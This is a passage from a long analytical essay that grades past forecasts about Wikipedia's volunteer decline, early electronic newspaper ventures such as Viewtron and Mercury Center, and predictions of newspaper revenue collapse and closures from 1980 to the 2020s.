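Goldman's other argument, about tired volunteers, soon began to look better. The number of *active editors* on English Wikipedia, people who make at least five edits in a month, peaked at 54,510 in March 2007, according to ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*. In late 2009, Wikimedia said the number had fallen to about 40,000 and stayed there for a year and a half. By 2014, it had fallen further, to about 30,000.

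The anti-spam tools may have contributed to falling retention. A 2013 study by Halfaker and colleagues, summarised in Henner's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), found that semi-automated tools also rejected well-meaning newcomers, and that these rejections predicted the fall. If the tools did contribute, they helped to set off Goldman's second mechanism while helping to save Wikipedia from his first. Goldman also blamed established editors' hostility to outsiders, but he allowed for the harmless explanation that a mature encyclopedia has less left to write.

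Journalists were more pessimistic. Gawker ran the headline "Wikipedia Is Slowly Dying" in 2011, an opinion piece in the New York Times asked in 2015 whether Wikipedia could survive, and by 2017 people were writing of an "extinction event". Some feared that Wikipedia would not survive the move to smartphones, on which editing is awkward. None of the pieces Reagle describes gives a date or a threshold, so they cannot be scored. English Wikipedia lost about 3,300 active editors a year from 2007 to 2014. If it had kept losing that many each year, it would have had none left by around 2023. If it had instead kept losing the same percentage each year, it would have about 11,000 today.

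Instead the decline stopped, and Reagle found that the number of active editors never dropped below 29,000 between 2014 and 2019. In May 2026 Wikipedia listed 37,167 users with more than five edits in the previous month, about two thirds of the 2007 peak. Volunteers update this figure irregularly, and it may not count edits in quite the same way as the older series, so the apparent rise since 2014 is less certain than the end of the decline. Research that Reagle cites found that wikis often grow quickly and then level off. Wikis would have been a better reference class than commercial encyclopedias or the Open Directory, although there were few old wikis to look at in 2009.

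Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, use a looser measure that includes anyone who has made at least one edit in 30 days. They report more than 600,000 active users across all languages, 45% of them on the English edition. The English edition therefore has about 270,000 active users by this measure, seven times the other figure.

Reagle himself predicted in 2020 that Wikipedia would still exist in ten years and would not be "a husk of unchanging articles". He also expected its endowment to have reached its $100 million goal by then, which it did in 2021. The main prediction is a safe one, as Reagle clearly intended.

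The newest warnings are more specific about the causes of decline than about when it would become fatal. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, gives the movement until January 2028 to change how it earns money, recruits volunteers and deals with AI, after which it will be "managing decline". He calls this two-year deadline a gut feeling. Part of the worry is that AI answers are already drawing readers away from the site. He reports that new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, from 317,000 a month to 202,000, while edits rose by 37%, and concludes that fewer people are doing more of the work.

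The number of active editors on English Wikipedia has not shrunk in that way, but a steady total could hide an ageing group. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) groups editors by the year they joined. On Italian Wikipedia, newer arrivals are steadily replacing the founders' generation, while on the German edition, 142 of the 168 administrator appointments went to people who had joined by 2010. Figures like the German ones are a better starting point for reviving Goldman's argument about tired volunteers than the total number of editors.

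## Early forecasts about electronic newspapers, 1980 to 1999

Newspaper companies began sending articles to home computers in 1980, more than a decade before the web was in common use. Their first services lost money, and many executives concluded that computers did not threaten them yet. In the 1990s forecasters argued over whether people would want to read a newspaper on a screen. Few of them asked what would happen if classified advertisements moved to computers without the news.

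### The *Examiner* by telephone

In July 1980 the *Columbus Dispatch* in Ohio became the first of eleven American newspapers to put its text on CompuServe, an online service that customers dialled into from home. The *San Francisco Examiner* joined in 1981, according to *The 11*, a short history of the trial from the University of Florida. KRON, a local television station, reported that downloading the paper took two hours and cost $10, at $5 an hour. Time later noted that the printed edition cost 20 cents on the street. David Cole of the *Examiner* told KRON, "We're not in it to make money", according to the San Francisco Press Club's *Internet newspaper introduced in SF in 1981*. About 500 people in the Bay Area were interested. San Francisco had only 2,000 to 3,000 home computer users at the time, according to the NZ Herald.

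The Christian Science Monitor's *Can computers take the paper out of 'newspaper'?* reported that more than 19,500 households had subscribed to CompuServe by February 1982, but the package also included banking, electronic mail and games. An editor in the trial said newspapers accounted for 5% of CompuServe's usage and chat for 20%. The president of the Associated Press, the news agency that ran the trial with CompuServe, linked the service's growth to the newspapers, but most people credited Radio Shack, an electronics chain that had started selling cheap terminals. The trial ended in June 1982, and newspaper executives said it had cost them and their readers too much.

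### Viewtron

Knight-Ridder, which owned the *Miami Herald* and about thirty other papers, was more ambitious. In 1979 it began work on Viewtron, a *videotex* service, which sent pages of text and simple graphics over a telephone line to a terminal attached to a television set. James Batten, the executive in charge, called it "our Manhattan Project", according to Viewtron's first director of design, Roger Fidler, in his interview for Riptide (*Roger Fidler*). The commercial service opened in October 1983. Customers paid $600 to $900 for the terminal, $12 a month and $1 an hour for the telephone line, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2003).

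According to the American Journalism Review, *Business Week* reported in June 1981 that hundreds of companies were confident videotex would be "big business" by 1990. The consultancy Booz Allen & Hamilton expected electronic retailing to be worth $50 billion to $60 billion by the mid-1990s. Poynter estimated that American online shopping reached $70 billion only around 2003, and people shopped on the web rather than through videotex.

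Viewtron had 2,700 subscribers after a year and cost Knight-Ridder about $17 million in 1984. In 1985 the company began selling software that let people use the service from a home computer. In Viewtron's last six months, subscribers rose from about 3,000 to more than 20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight-Ridder is closing its videotext service* (1986). The service still made no profit, and Knight-Ridder closed it in March 1986 after spending about $50 million on it.

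Batten concluded that videotex was "not likely to be a threat" to newspapers' advertising or readership any time soon, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Newspaper That Almost Seized the Future* (2011), a history of the company's *San Jose Mercury News*. His forecast was literally correct, since videotex soon disappeared. But executives elsewhere saw its failure as evidence against electronic news in general. At a publishers' meeting that spring, the outgoing president of the Newspaper Advertising Bureau saw "few if any real problems" in the short term, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Old Demons at Bay*.

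A simpler explanation for the small audience is that few people could connect. According to *Times Mirror to End Its Gateway Videotex Service*, a Los Angeles Times report on the closure of a rival, Americans had about 12 million home computers, but only about 1 million owners had a modem, which connects a computer to a telephone line. Viewtron's subscriber numbers were therefore weak evidence of what people would want once most of them could connect.

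Fidler says that Viewtron's customers told interviewers they wanted news, but the company's own research found that they mostly used email, chat, auctions and games. A forecaster who trusted the interviews would have overestimated the role of newspapers in online services.

### Fidler's tablet

In 1981 Fidler wrote an essay imagining newspapers on thin, magazine-sized touch screens. He expected them by 2000 or soon afterwards. Viewtron's editor called this a "nut ball idea". Kennedy (2024), in *Roger Fidler predicted the future of news delivery*, calls the version Fidler was presenting in the early 1990s "stunningly close" to later tablets and smartphones. Apple released the iPad in April 2010.

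Fidler told Riptide that his timing had been good, citing a scenario in his 1997 book in which tablets found a large audience on 21 September 2010. But he had also given other dates. In *What Are We So Afraid Of?* (Fidler 1992), he expected tablets to be commonplace by the end of that decade, about ten years too early. In 1993 he thought that electronic editions would take off by 1995 and compete fully with print by about 2010, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University. In 1995 he told Knight-Ridder that the technology could support a business in about five years. Quoting only his most accurate date makes him look more precise than he was. He also forecast in 1992 that printing presses would matter far less within twenty years, which was about right.

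He was wrong about who would profit. In the 1992 essay he argued that newspapers were better placed than telephone companies because content would decide who succeeded. Neither won. Apple and Amazon sold the devices, and Amazon took a share of whatever people bought on them.

Knight-Ridder gave Fidler a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, in 1992, with an initial budget of about $350,000. Fidler says its spending never exceeded $1 million; the company's revenue was $2.8 billion in 1995. Tony Ridder, who took over that year when Batten died, closed the laboratory because he wanted projects that would make money quickly.

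### Mercury Center

Ridder bet on San Jose. In a January 1990 report to him, Bob Ingle, the editor of the *Mercury News*, had predicted flat screens, portable devices and online "communities of interest". Ingle wanted a cheap experiment that would "extend the life and preserve the franchise of the newspaper". In May 1993 Mercury Center opened on America Online (AOL), a dial-up service, for $9.95 a month plus hourly charges.

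The stated expectations were modest. Poynter (2025) quotes the paper's director of electronic publishing as saying at the launch, "We don't know how electronic media is going to develop". In the Los Angeles Times' *Stop the Presses* (1994), Ingle said that nobody could evaluate the results for two years. By early 1994 about 5,000 people had signed up, fewer than 2% of the paper's readers.

Mercury Center moved to the web in January 1995 and began charging for access a few months later. By late May it had 2,700 web subscribers and monthly revenue of $120,000, including $19,000 from electronic classifieds. That was roughly 0.6% of what the newspaper was earning, which was about $250 million a year. When an employee suggested making the site free to attract advertisers, managers feared that this would shrink the *Mercury News* to a $25 million business. They dropped the fee in 1998, and the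 paper's revenue that year was $288 million.

Other publishers were more certain that early movers would win. David Easterly, the president of Cox Newspapers, predicted that electronic news would "murder" only the companies that stood back (McKenna, 1993, *The Future is Now*). Knight-Ridder had been more active in electronic news than almost any of its rivals, but its investors forced it to sell itself in 2006. The company is an imperfect counterexample to Easterly's prediction, because it had dropped several of its experiments when they did not make money quickly.

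### Ten years to live

In an April 1993 speech that *Wired* magazine published as "Mediasaurus", Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, said it was likely that the mass media would be "gone within ten years". He named the *New York Times* and the commercial television networks as candidates. CBS News' *Michael Crichton Predicted Media Demise* quotes him as saying, "I use the term extinction literally". He argued that the media made a shoddy product, as American carmakers once had, and that customers would leave when something better appeared. He expected the replacement to be artificial intelligence agents that would search databases and assemble a personal front page for each reader.

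Fourteen months before the deadline, the columnist Jack Shafer checked Michael Crichton's forecast in Slate's *Who You Calling Mediasaurus?* and found the *Times* still publishing daily. Crichton replied, "I doubt I'm wrong, it's just too early", and added that news had become even worse since 1993. Shafer pointed out that if poor quality was killing the media, a further decline should have killed them sooner. In *Michael Crichton, Vindicated*, Shafer (2008) reversed his verdict because extinction now looked on target. That was too generous. Newspapers were in serious trouble by then, but Crichton had forecast literal extinction by a set date, and it had not happened.

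Jakob Nielsen, an expert on website usability, reached a similar conclusion with a more careful argument. *The End of Legacy Media* (Nielsen, 1998) predicted that the web would replace most media formats, including newspapers, in five to ten years. Nielsen thought these formats were separate only because of hardware limits. Print could not show film, and broadcasters could not transmit a long article. The internet was also limited, because connections were slow and people read about 25% more slowly from a monitor than from paper. But Nielsen estimated that users' bandwidth grew by 50% a year, which would make connections 7.6 times as fast after five years and 58 times as fast after ten. He also expected everyone to have sharp screens within ten years, and concluded that all computer users would prefer the web to printed pages by around 2008.

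Nielsen forecast bandwidth well, as web video was common by 2008, but screens as sharp as paper were not. His conclusion was also wrong for newspapers. By Gentzkow's figures, Americans in 2008 still spent more than ten times as long with printed papers as on newspaper websites. Better hardware let people switch, but Nielsen could not tell from it how quickly they would give up a habit. He was more perceptive about publishers, doubting that many would treat print as a source of cash with at most ten years left.

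### Papers will survive

The newspaper analyst John Morton argued in *Papers Will Survive Newest Technology* (*American Journalism Review*, June 1993) that most people did not need instant information and would go on reading the news at home, where newspapers delivered it cheaply. He expected electronic publishing to take "a long time" to make serious inroads because printing was so efficient. He compared futurists who disagreed to people who had expected everyone to commute by personal helicopter after the Second World War.

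In February 1995, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer known for tracking down a computer hacker, wrote in *Newsweek* that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". He complained about the glow of computer screens and wrote that nobody could take a laptop to the beach. A newspaper association official had made a similar argument in 1982, telling *The Christian Science Monitor* that a computer could not go on the bus. The argument held until smartphones arrived. Stoll gave no date for his forecast, which looked right for more than a decade and then became steadily harder to defend.

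Morton (2010) returned to his column in *A Daunting Look Back* after a student asked about it. He called its headline "unduly optimistic" and admitted that he had not foreseen the explosive growth of the internet. He still believed that newspapers would survive, but with a diminished presence and without the 20% to 30% profit margins of the 1990s. He gave himself credit for predicting that children who learned from screens would find them as natural as a newspaper. He also admitted that he tried to include enough caveats in his forecasts to leave himself "a backdoor escape".

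In May 1993, shortly before Morton's column, journalists on a CompuServe forum debated the question "Are Newspapers Dead?" Frank Catalano, who had taken part, found a printout twenty years later and graded its predictions in GeekWire's *Memo from 1993*. He had predicted flat, foldable screens that would filter the day's stories, and he marked this as mostly accurate. He gave a higher mark to the forecast that households would own several such devices, as they did radios. He gave the lowest mark to the prediction that telephone companies, television networks and film studios would fight over the technology and so slow the death of newspapers. Most of the new ways of getting news came instead from software and hardware entrepreneurs. Catalano thought the group had been right as often as wrong, but obsessed with the form of the device.

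### Who worried about the classifieds

Forecasters outside the forum were also preoccupied with screens and reading habits. They often agreed that these would decide whether newspapers survived, even when they disagreed about the outcome.

| Forecast | Main arguments | Warning about classifieds |
|---|---|---|
| Fidler, 1992: tablets within the decade | Better screens, the cost of presses, the value of content | None |
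| Crichton, 1993: extinction in ten years | Poor quality, personalised news | None |
| Morton, 1993: print survives | Reading at home, cheap printing | Yes |
| Stoll, 1995: no online replacement | Unpleasant screens, portability | None |
| Nielsen, 1998: most formats die by 2008 | Bandwidth, screen resolution | None |

Morton warned, under a cheerful headline, that electronic operators would "go after the backbone of newspaper advertising revenue", meaning local retail and classified advertising, and wrote that this threat alone justified investing in electronic publishing. A few months later Victor Perry of the *Los Angeles Times* told McKenna that rivals might take the advertising and leave newspapers with "an editorial product with no advertising to support it". When editors asked Tony Ridder in 1995 what kept him awake at night, he answered "electronic classified". Ingle went furthest,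 predicting at an industry conference in 1997 that newspapers would lose their monopoly on classifieds and, with it, the money that paid for their journalism.

These men were right about the direction and much of the cause, but they expected the wrong competitors. Morton feared electronic Yellow Pages and cable channels, Perry feared interactive television, and Ingle feared Microsoft, which had launched a network of city guides. Microsoft sold the guides in 1999. By then the job site Monster.com was attracting some of the *Mercury News*'s best recruitment advertisers, and Craig Newmark had been running free listings from his San Francisco apartment since 1995. Fidler had predicted in 1992 that many small firms, rather than a few large ones, would weaken newspapers, but he did not connect this with classifieds.

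Executives also saw little in their accounts to alarm them. Knight-Ridder's classified revenue grew by 13% in 1995, and employment listings at the *Mercury News* rose by 36%. Newspaper advertising did not begin to fall steeply until after 2005, so a publisher who had acted on Ridder's fear at once would have given up years of good profits. Still, nine companies formed the New Century Network in 1995, an alliance that planned, among other things, to pool their classifieds online. It broke up in 1998 amid infighting, according to Digital Deliverance's *Why 1998 Was The Turning Point For Newspapers*.

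Knight-Ridder also had the chance to buy into a possible competitor in 1996, when Jeff Skoll, eBay's second employee, offered it a stake in the online auction site. Ingle told the Columbia Journalism Review that he had wanted a controlling share, but that Ridder could not see how auctions fitted the classified business. Mary Jean Connors, a senior executive close to Ridder, did not dispute the decision. She said the company had looked at "a million things" and nobody could tell which would succeed.

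## Forecasts of newspaper revenue and of the last printed paper

Ridder and Ingle saw the danger to classified advertising in the 1990s but did not quantify it. Forecasters in the 2000s gave figures, but some underestimated the decline of newspapers and others overestimated it. Stock analysts expected newspaper advertising to decline gently for decades, but it almost halved in five years. Commentators who named a date for the end of newspapers expected it much too soon, and nearly 900 American dailies are still printed.

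### Revenue and circulation since 1980

American newspapers' advertising revenue peaked at $49.4 billion in 2005. By 2022 it had fallen to $9.8 billion, roughly the same as in 1976 even before adjusting for inflation. The table gives selected years from Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023), in each year's dollars.

| Year | Advertising ($bn) | Payments by readers ($bn) | Weekday circulation of dailies (millions) |
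|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 62.2 |
| 2000 | 48.7 | 10.5 | 55.8 |
| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 | 53.3 |
| 2007 | 45.4 | 10.3 | 50.7 |
| 2009 | 27.6 | 10.1 | 45.7 |
| 2012 | 25.3 | 10.4 | 43.4 |
| 2016 | 18.3 | 10.9 | 34.7 |
| 2019 | 12.9 | 11.0 | 26.0 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 20.9 |

Readers kept spending about the same total on newspapers while buying far fewer copies, because publishers raised prices and some sold online subscriptions.

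The later figures are rougher than the earlier ones. The industry's trade association stopped publishing revenue data in 2013, so Pew estimated revenue for the following years from the accounts of listed companies. By 2022 there were only four such companies, which owned about 300 dailies. The circulation column also leaves out most digital subscribers to the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Adding them would raise the 2022 circulation figure to 43.0 million.

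### Merrill Lynch's thirty years

In a 2005 note to investors, Lauren Rich Fine, who followed newspaper companies for the investment bank Merrill Lynch, saw no "cliffs on the horizon" and expected "a gentle long term descent" (*Wall Street Sours on Newspaper Stocks as Threats from the Internet Multiply*). She understood the cause, writing that classified advertisements were better online because people could search them and they cost less. But newspapers' share of American advertising had already fallen from 36.7% in 1949 to 18% in 2004, and their advertising revenue had kept growing because the whole market grew faster than their share shrank. That history made a gentle descent a natural forecast.

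*May Be Decades Before Online Sustains Newspapers* (Saba, 2006) reports Fine's forecasts from October 2006. She expected print advertising to fall by 1.5% a year, and online advertising to grow at double-digit rates until 2012 and by 5% a year after that. She expected the industry's cash flow to be flat or slightly down for the next twenty years. *Experts clash on progress of web ads* quotes her as saying that online advertising would not pass half of the total until "more than 30 years from now".

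Saba calls this a back-of-the-envelope projection, so it is easy to redo, but the published figures for its starting point conflict. *Newspapers miss out on huge growth in digital ad revenue* (2015), from LION Publishers, an association of local news sites, puts print advertising at $46.6 billion in 2007. But *Bridging the Abyss*, Layton's 2008 article for the *American Journalism Review*, gives the trade association's figure for 2007 as $42.2 billion. The $46.6 billion fits 2006, when Pew puts total advertising at $49.3 billion, which leaves $2.7 billion for online.

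Fine didn't say which double-digit rate she had in mind, so the calculation here assumes 20%. That rate fits her "more than 30 years" and is close to newspapers' online growth of just under 19% in 2007.

At a loss of 1.5% a year, print revenue falls from $46.6 billion in 2006 to $42.6 billion in 2012 (46.6 × 0.985^6). At 20% growth a year, online revenue rises from $2.7 billion to $8.1 billion over the same period (2.7 × 1.2^6), which leaves print 5.3 times as large as online. After 2012, online grows by 5% a year while print keeps shrinking by 1.5%, so the ratio of online to print rises by a factor of about 1.066 each year (1.05 ÷ 0.985). At that rate, online revenue matches print after 26 years, in 2038 (1.066^26 is about 5.3).

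| Year | Print ($bn) | Online ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Online share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, starting point | 46.6 | 2.7 | 49.3 | 5% |
| 2012, projected | 42.6 | 8.1 | 50.6 | 16% |
| 2022, projected | 36.6 | 13.1 | 49.7 | 26% |
| 2038, projected | 28.7 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 50% |
| 2022, actual | 5.1 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 48% |

The crossing date depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Growth of 10% a year until 2012 moves it to about 2046, and growth of 30% moves it to about 2030. Fine also put online's current share at 6% to 7%, compared with the 5% used here, and using her figure brings the date forward by two to four years. All of these versions have newspapers earning more than $44 billion from advertising in 2022, when they actually earned $9.8 billion.

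### Half of much less

Fine overestimated newspapers' digital advertising revenue, although judging her forecast only by the date when digital reached half of the total would suggest that she underestimated it. Digital made up 48% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2022, some fifteen years ahead of her schedule, but newspapers were earning only a little over a third of the digital revenue that her assumptions implied. The digital share rose faster than she expected because print advertising fell by about 13% a year instead of 1.5%. Digital advertising grew by only about 3.5% a year.

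Digital's share of newspaper advertising revenue rose from 5% in 2006 to about half by about 2022, and nearly all of that rise came from the collapse of print. If digital advertising had not grown at all after 2006 and print had fallen as it did, digital's share would still have reached 35%. If print had instead followed the gentle path Fine forecast and digital had grown as it did, the share in 2022 would have been 11%. Publishers in 2006 would probably have been delighted by a forecast that digital would reach half of the total.

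The 48% comes from listed companies that report digital revenue separately, so it is only a rough guide to the whole industry. But other figures support the same conclusion. LION Publishers reports that newspapers' digital revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 2007 to $3.5 billion in 2014, while Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL earned $30.9 billion from digital advertising in 2014.

Fine's rate of decline was too low even for the threat she described. Losing 1.5% a year for thirty years removes about 36% of print revenue. The journalism professor Philip Meyer noted in *The Elite Newspaper of the Future* (2008) that classified advertising made up 40% of newspapers' advertising revenue in 2000. Fine's projection was therefore equivalent to newspapers losing most of their classified revenue over three decades and no other revenue. Gentzkow's figures show that most of the classified revenue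 was gone within seven years.

Shane Richmond, the news editor of the London *Telegraph*'s website, disagreed with Fine at the time because he didn't believe the trend would stay straight. He thought print would decline slowly and then, probably within ten years, "fall off a cliff". He didn't say how large the drop would be, which makes his forecast easier to get right than Fine's. But American newspapers lost 44% of their advertising revenue between 2006 and 2009, which surely counts as such a fall.

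### Forecasts for the next year

Analysts were also too optimistic about single years, and their errors grew as the decline sped up. Fine's 2005 note cut her forecast of advertising growth for that year from 3.3% to 2.4%, almost exactly the 2.5% in Pew's series. The bank was less accurate about eleven large newspaper companies, for which it had projected 4% growth in 2005. They grew 2%, according to MediaPost's *Newspapers Miss '05 Ad Projections, '06 Outlook Remains Weak*.

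Fine first forecast growth of 2.8% for 2006, then cut her forecast to 2.0% and, in stages, to 1.2%. Revenue fell by 0.3%. MediaPost's *Newspaper Outlook Dubbed Deeply Depressing, Ad Business Shifting To Online* (2006) reported that she had cut her growth forecast for 2007 from 1.4% to 1.1%. Revenue fell by 7.9% that year. Peter Appert, who covered newspapers for Goldman Sachs, forecast a fall of 7.9% for 2008 and told Layton that people might find his projections "not cautious enough". Revenue fell by 16.6% that year and by 27% in 2009.

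Each cut brought the forecast closer to the latest results, but by then revenue had fallen further. Past recoveries also seemed to support the analysts. Newspaper advertising fell 9% in 2001 but reached a new record four years later, and it had recovered from the downturn of the early 1990s as well. Fine worried that the next recovery would be "more muted" because classified ads were leaving newspapers, but she still expected one.

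A forecast that extrapolated from a bad year was also too optimistic. In 2007 Mark Potts, a consultant to newspaper websites, published a chart that extended the trends he saw at the time, with print revenue falling by 5% a year and online revenue growing by 20%. It showed total revenue falling until about 2012, levelling off and then climbing. The next year Layton redid the chart with the actual revenue for 2007 and Appert's growth rates for 2008, and called the result a disaster.

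| Projection | Print, per year | Online, per year | Online overtakes print | Total advertising in 2019 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, 2006 (assuming 20% growth online) | −1.5% | +20% to 2012, then +5% | 2038 | 49.6 |
| Potts, 2007 | −5% | +20% | 2018 | 55.5 |
| Layton, 2008 | −9.3% | +10% | 2021 | 23.1 |
| Actual, 2006–2022 | −12.9% | +3.5% | About 2023 | 12.9 |

The revenue Layton considered disastrous was nearly twice what newspapers earned in 2019. His date for online revenue overtaking print was within a couple of years of the right one, but he had overestimated both print and online revenue, and the two errors partly cancelled out in the ratio. However, he was showing where one year's rates would lead if they continued, and Appert had offered those rates for 2008 only.

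Potts hoped his chart would start a conversation. Hardly anyone responded, and nobody challenged his numbers. Forecasts that gave a date for the end of newspapers got far more attention.

### Ten newspapers and eighteen months

Some financial analysts were too slow to predict newspapers' decline, but other forecasters expected rapid closures. In December 2008 the credit rating firm Fitch expected newspapers to default and close during 2009, and thought that several cities could be left without a daily, according to *Newspaper D-Day in 2010?* (2008). In April 2009 the columnist Michael Wolff told a panel that 80% of newspapers would be gone in about 18 months. There were still about 1,430 dailies, according to Nieman Lab's *80 percent of newspapers gone in 18 months?* (2009), so his forecast implied about 1,140 closures by October 2010.

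Douglas McIntyre (2009), the editor of the financial website 24/7 Wall St., named ten large papers in *The Ten Major Newspapers That Will Fold Or Go Digital Next*, published in March. He thought eight of the country's fifty largest dailies might stop publishing within eighteen months. He chose the ten by their owners' finances, the competition in their cities and reports of their losses. The *Boston Globe* was losing $1 million a week by several accounts, the *San Francisco Chronicle* had lost as much as $70 million in 2008, and the owner of the *Minneapolis Star Tribune* was bankrupt.

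Several of the papers objected. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ten Major Newspapers That Will Fold Or Go Digital, An Update* (2009), published two weeks after the first version, McIntyre answered that none of the ten would promise to stay open for eighteen months. He also quietly changed the date by which the *Chronicle* might exist only online from the middle of 2009 to the beginning of 2010.

About nineteen months after the list appeared, the public radio programme On the Media reported that all of the papers on it were still publishing. McIntyre told the programme that he had picked "the wrong newspapers" but had been right in spirit, since papers in Denver, Seattle and Arizona had gone out of business. This is a poor defence, because he had written in the first paragraph of his list that the Denver paper had already closed and that the Seattle one would almost certainly close or move online, so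 only the Arizona closure was news. He also argued that cutting circulation by 10% to 20% in a year was hardly different from closing, but that definition would have counted many newspapers that were still publishing as closed.

McIntyre treated a company in financial trouble as a newspaper about to close. The *Star Tribune* said it had made $26 million in 2008, so its most urgent problem was debt, and a company can shed debt in bankruptcy while its paper keeps printing. Publishers could also cut costs much further than he assumed. The blogger Paul Gillin (2009) credited union concessions and deep cuts with bringing the Boston and San Francisco papers "back from the brink". McIntyre's attention to local competition was sounder. Margaret Sullivan, the editor of the *Buffalo News*, told On the Media that almost all the papers that closed had a rival in their city or region.

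The recession also gave forecasters an extreme year to extrapolate from. If newspaper advertising had kept falling at its 2009 rate, it would have been about $2 billion in 2017. Instead it fell 6% in 2010 and was still $16.5 billion in 2017.

### Dawson's extinction timeline

In August 2010 the futurist Ross Dawson predicted that newspapers in their current form would be irrelevant in Australia by 2022. Two months later, his *Newspaper extinction timeline* (Dawson, 2010) gave the year in which newspapers would become "insignificant" in more than fifty countries, starting with the United States in 2017 and the United Kingdom and Iceland in 2019. The dates for Germany and Argentina were 2030 and 2039. Dawson listed the factors he had considered, such as the price of tablets, government support and the age of the population, but gave no calculation of the years from these factors.

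He also did not define "insignificant". By 2014 he was using a threshold of less than 2.5% of total advertising revenue, according to a news report reposted by Toner News, *U.S To Face Newspaper Extinction By 2017*. He had therefore set the threshold before the first deadline, but several years after choosing the date. It covers only printed news, so a publisher that moved online could thrive while its newspaper went "extinct".

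When the American deadline arrived, Dawson (2017), in *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, admitted that he had been "definitely wrong". He didn't calculate by how much, but it can be roughly estimated. LION Publishers' figures imply that American advertisers spent about $181 billion in 2014, 9% of it in printed newspapers. In 2017 newspapers earned about $11.4 billion from print advertising. For that to be less than 2.5% of the total, American advertisers would have had to spend over $455 billion, two and a half times as much as in 2014.

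By 2022, print advertising had fallen to about $5.1 billion, which is under 2.5% of any total advertising market above $203 billion. The market almost certainly reached that size, since it needed to grow by only 12% in eight years. American newspapers therefore probably crossed Dawson's threshold between 2020 and 2022, three to five years later than he forecast. But more than 900 dailies were still printing in 2025, which suggests that his threshold measured how much newspapers mattered to advertisers and was a poor guide to whether people could still buy one.

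Dawson says he doesn't believe in predictions and made these to provoke "strategic thought and action". In 2010 he still saw "enormous complacency" among newspaper executives. He reports that the timeline has given boards a sense of urgency, and it drew coverage in more than 30 countries within a week. But he heard that it had the opposite effect at one South African media company, where people took comfort from the date for their own cities, 2037.

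His two descriptions of the dates are hard to reconcile. In the notes to the 2010 timeline, he called them "best estimates given current trends". In 2017 he wrote that the earliest ones were "certainly provocative and intended to be so". If he chose those dates partly to provoke people, they were not his best estimates, and readers in 2010 had no way to know that. By 2017 he also thought many of the later dates were too distant, because newspaper advertising in China was already falling fast.

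### Meyer's straight line

Philip Meyer showed in his book *The Vanishing Newspaper* that if everyday reading kept declining in a straight line, the last reader would disappear in the 2040s. Newswatch's *A Bright Future for Newspapers* (2005) gives the month as October 2044 and quotes Meyer as calling it "an attention-getting device". In 2008 Meyer gave the date as April 2043 and complained that people had taken the wrong message from the book. He wrote that publishers would not keep printing until one reader was left, that the industry would collapse "long before then", and that straight-line trends do not continue indefinitely.

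Such a date means little, because it changes with the measure and the method of projection. Weekday circulation fell by an average of 0.55 million copies a year between 1990 and 2004, and at that rate it would reach zero in about 2103. Metzger (2025) estimates in *State of Local News Report*, a yearly survey from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, that the combined circulation of printed dailies and weeklies fell from about 120 million in 2005 to 38 million in 2025. If it kept falling by the same number of copies each year, it would reach zero around 2034. If it instead kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would still be above 13 million in 2043.

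Meyer admitted in 2008 that he had underestimated how quickly the internet would affect newspapers, and said he was ashamed that the book never mentioned Craig Newmark. A less famous forecast he made that year was more accurate. He expected surviving papers to print less often than daily and to update constantly on the web, and by 2025 fewer than a fifth of American dailies printed seven days a week. He also hoped that surviving papers would concentrate on analysis and investigation for educated readers, but the industry has lost more than three quarters of its jobs since 2005, which makes that difficult.

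### Counting the survivors

In a series of essays in August 2008 (Poynter, 2008), Vin Crosbie forecast that half of all American dailies would be gone "both online and in print", as Newspaper Death Watch summarised it. His forecast is the easiest to compare with a count of newspapers, although its deadline could mean 2019 or 2030.

Medill, which counts any paper that prints at least three times a week as a daily, found 1,566 dailies in 2005 and 937 in 2025. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports Medill's latest figure, nearly 900 in October 2026. The number has fallen by a little over 40% since 2005, so if Crosbie meant 2019, he was wrong.

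If Crosbie meant 2030, his forecast could still come close. Medill's count of dailies fell by about 40 in the past year. At that pace it would reach 783, half the 2005 figure, around the end of 2029, and 700, half of the 1,400 dailies in his forecast, about two years later. But Medill also stops counting a daily when it goes online-only or cuts back to two printed editions a week. Crosbie said the papers would be gone online too, and by that stricter standard far fewer than 40% have disappeared.

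The number of weekly papers, counting all that print less than three times a week, fell by 39% between 2005 and 2025, almost exactly the same percentage as dailies. Chains merged hundreds of suburban weeklies out of existence, and more recently small independent owners have retired without finding a buyer. Miles Groves, a former economist for the newspaper trade association, had told Layton in 2008 that he could see a future for small local papers, but that many big-city dailies would fail to make the transition. In 2017 Dawson also expected some small community papers to outlast city ones.

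The scores below use the five checks, leaving out the winner because none of these forecasts depended on naming one.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, 2006: print advertising falls 1.5% a year | Right | Seven times too much print revenue in 2022 | Far too slow | Right: classifieds moved online |
| Crosbie, 2008: half of dailies gone | Right | A little over 40% by 2026 | Too early for 2019, open for 2030 | Partly right: he blamed a uniform product for all readers |
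| McIntyre, 2009: eight of the fifty largest dailies gone | Right for the industry | None of the ten he named | Too early | Partly right: debt and losses led to cuts, not closure |
| Wolff, 2009: 80% of newspapers gone | Right | Twice the actual loss, even after 17 years | Far too early | None given |
| Dawson, 2010: under 2.5% of US advertising by 2017 | Right | More than twice the threshold in 2017 | Three to five years too early | Too many factors to test |
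| Meyer, 2008: a straight line reaches zero in 2043 | Right | Open | Open; he expected collapse sooner | Admitted that he underestimated the internet |

The Annenberg report that Gentzkow quoted also wrongly forecast that most major dailies would stop printing by about 2017. In 2025 the hundred largest dailies all still had a print edition, and 56 of them printed every day.

Advertising revenue has fallen by about 80% since 2005 and the number of newspapers by about 40%. Publishers kept many papers open by laying off staff and printing fewer pages on fewer days, so even a forecaster who knew the revenue exactly would have predicted too many closures.

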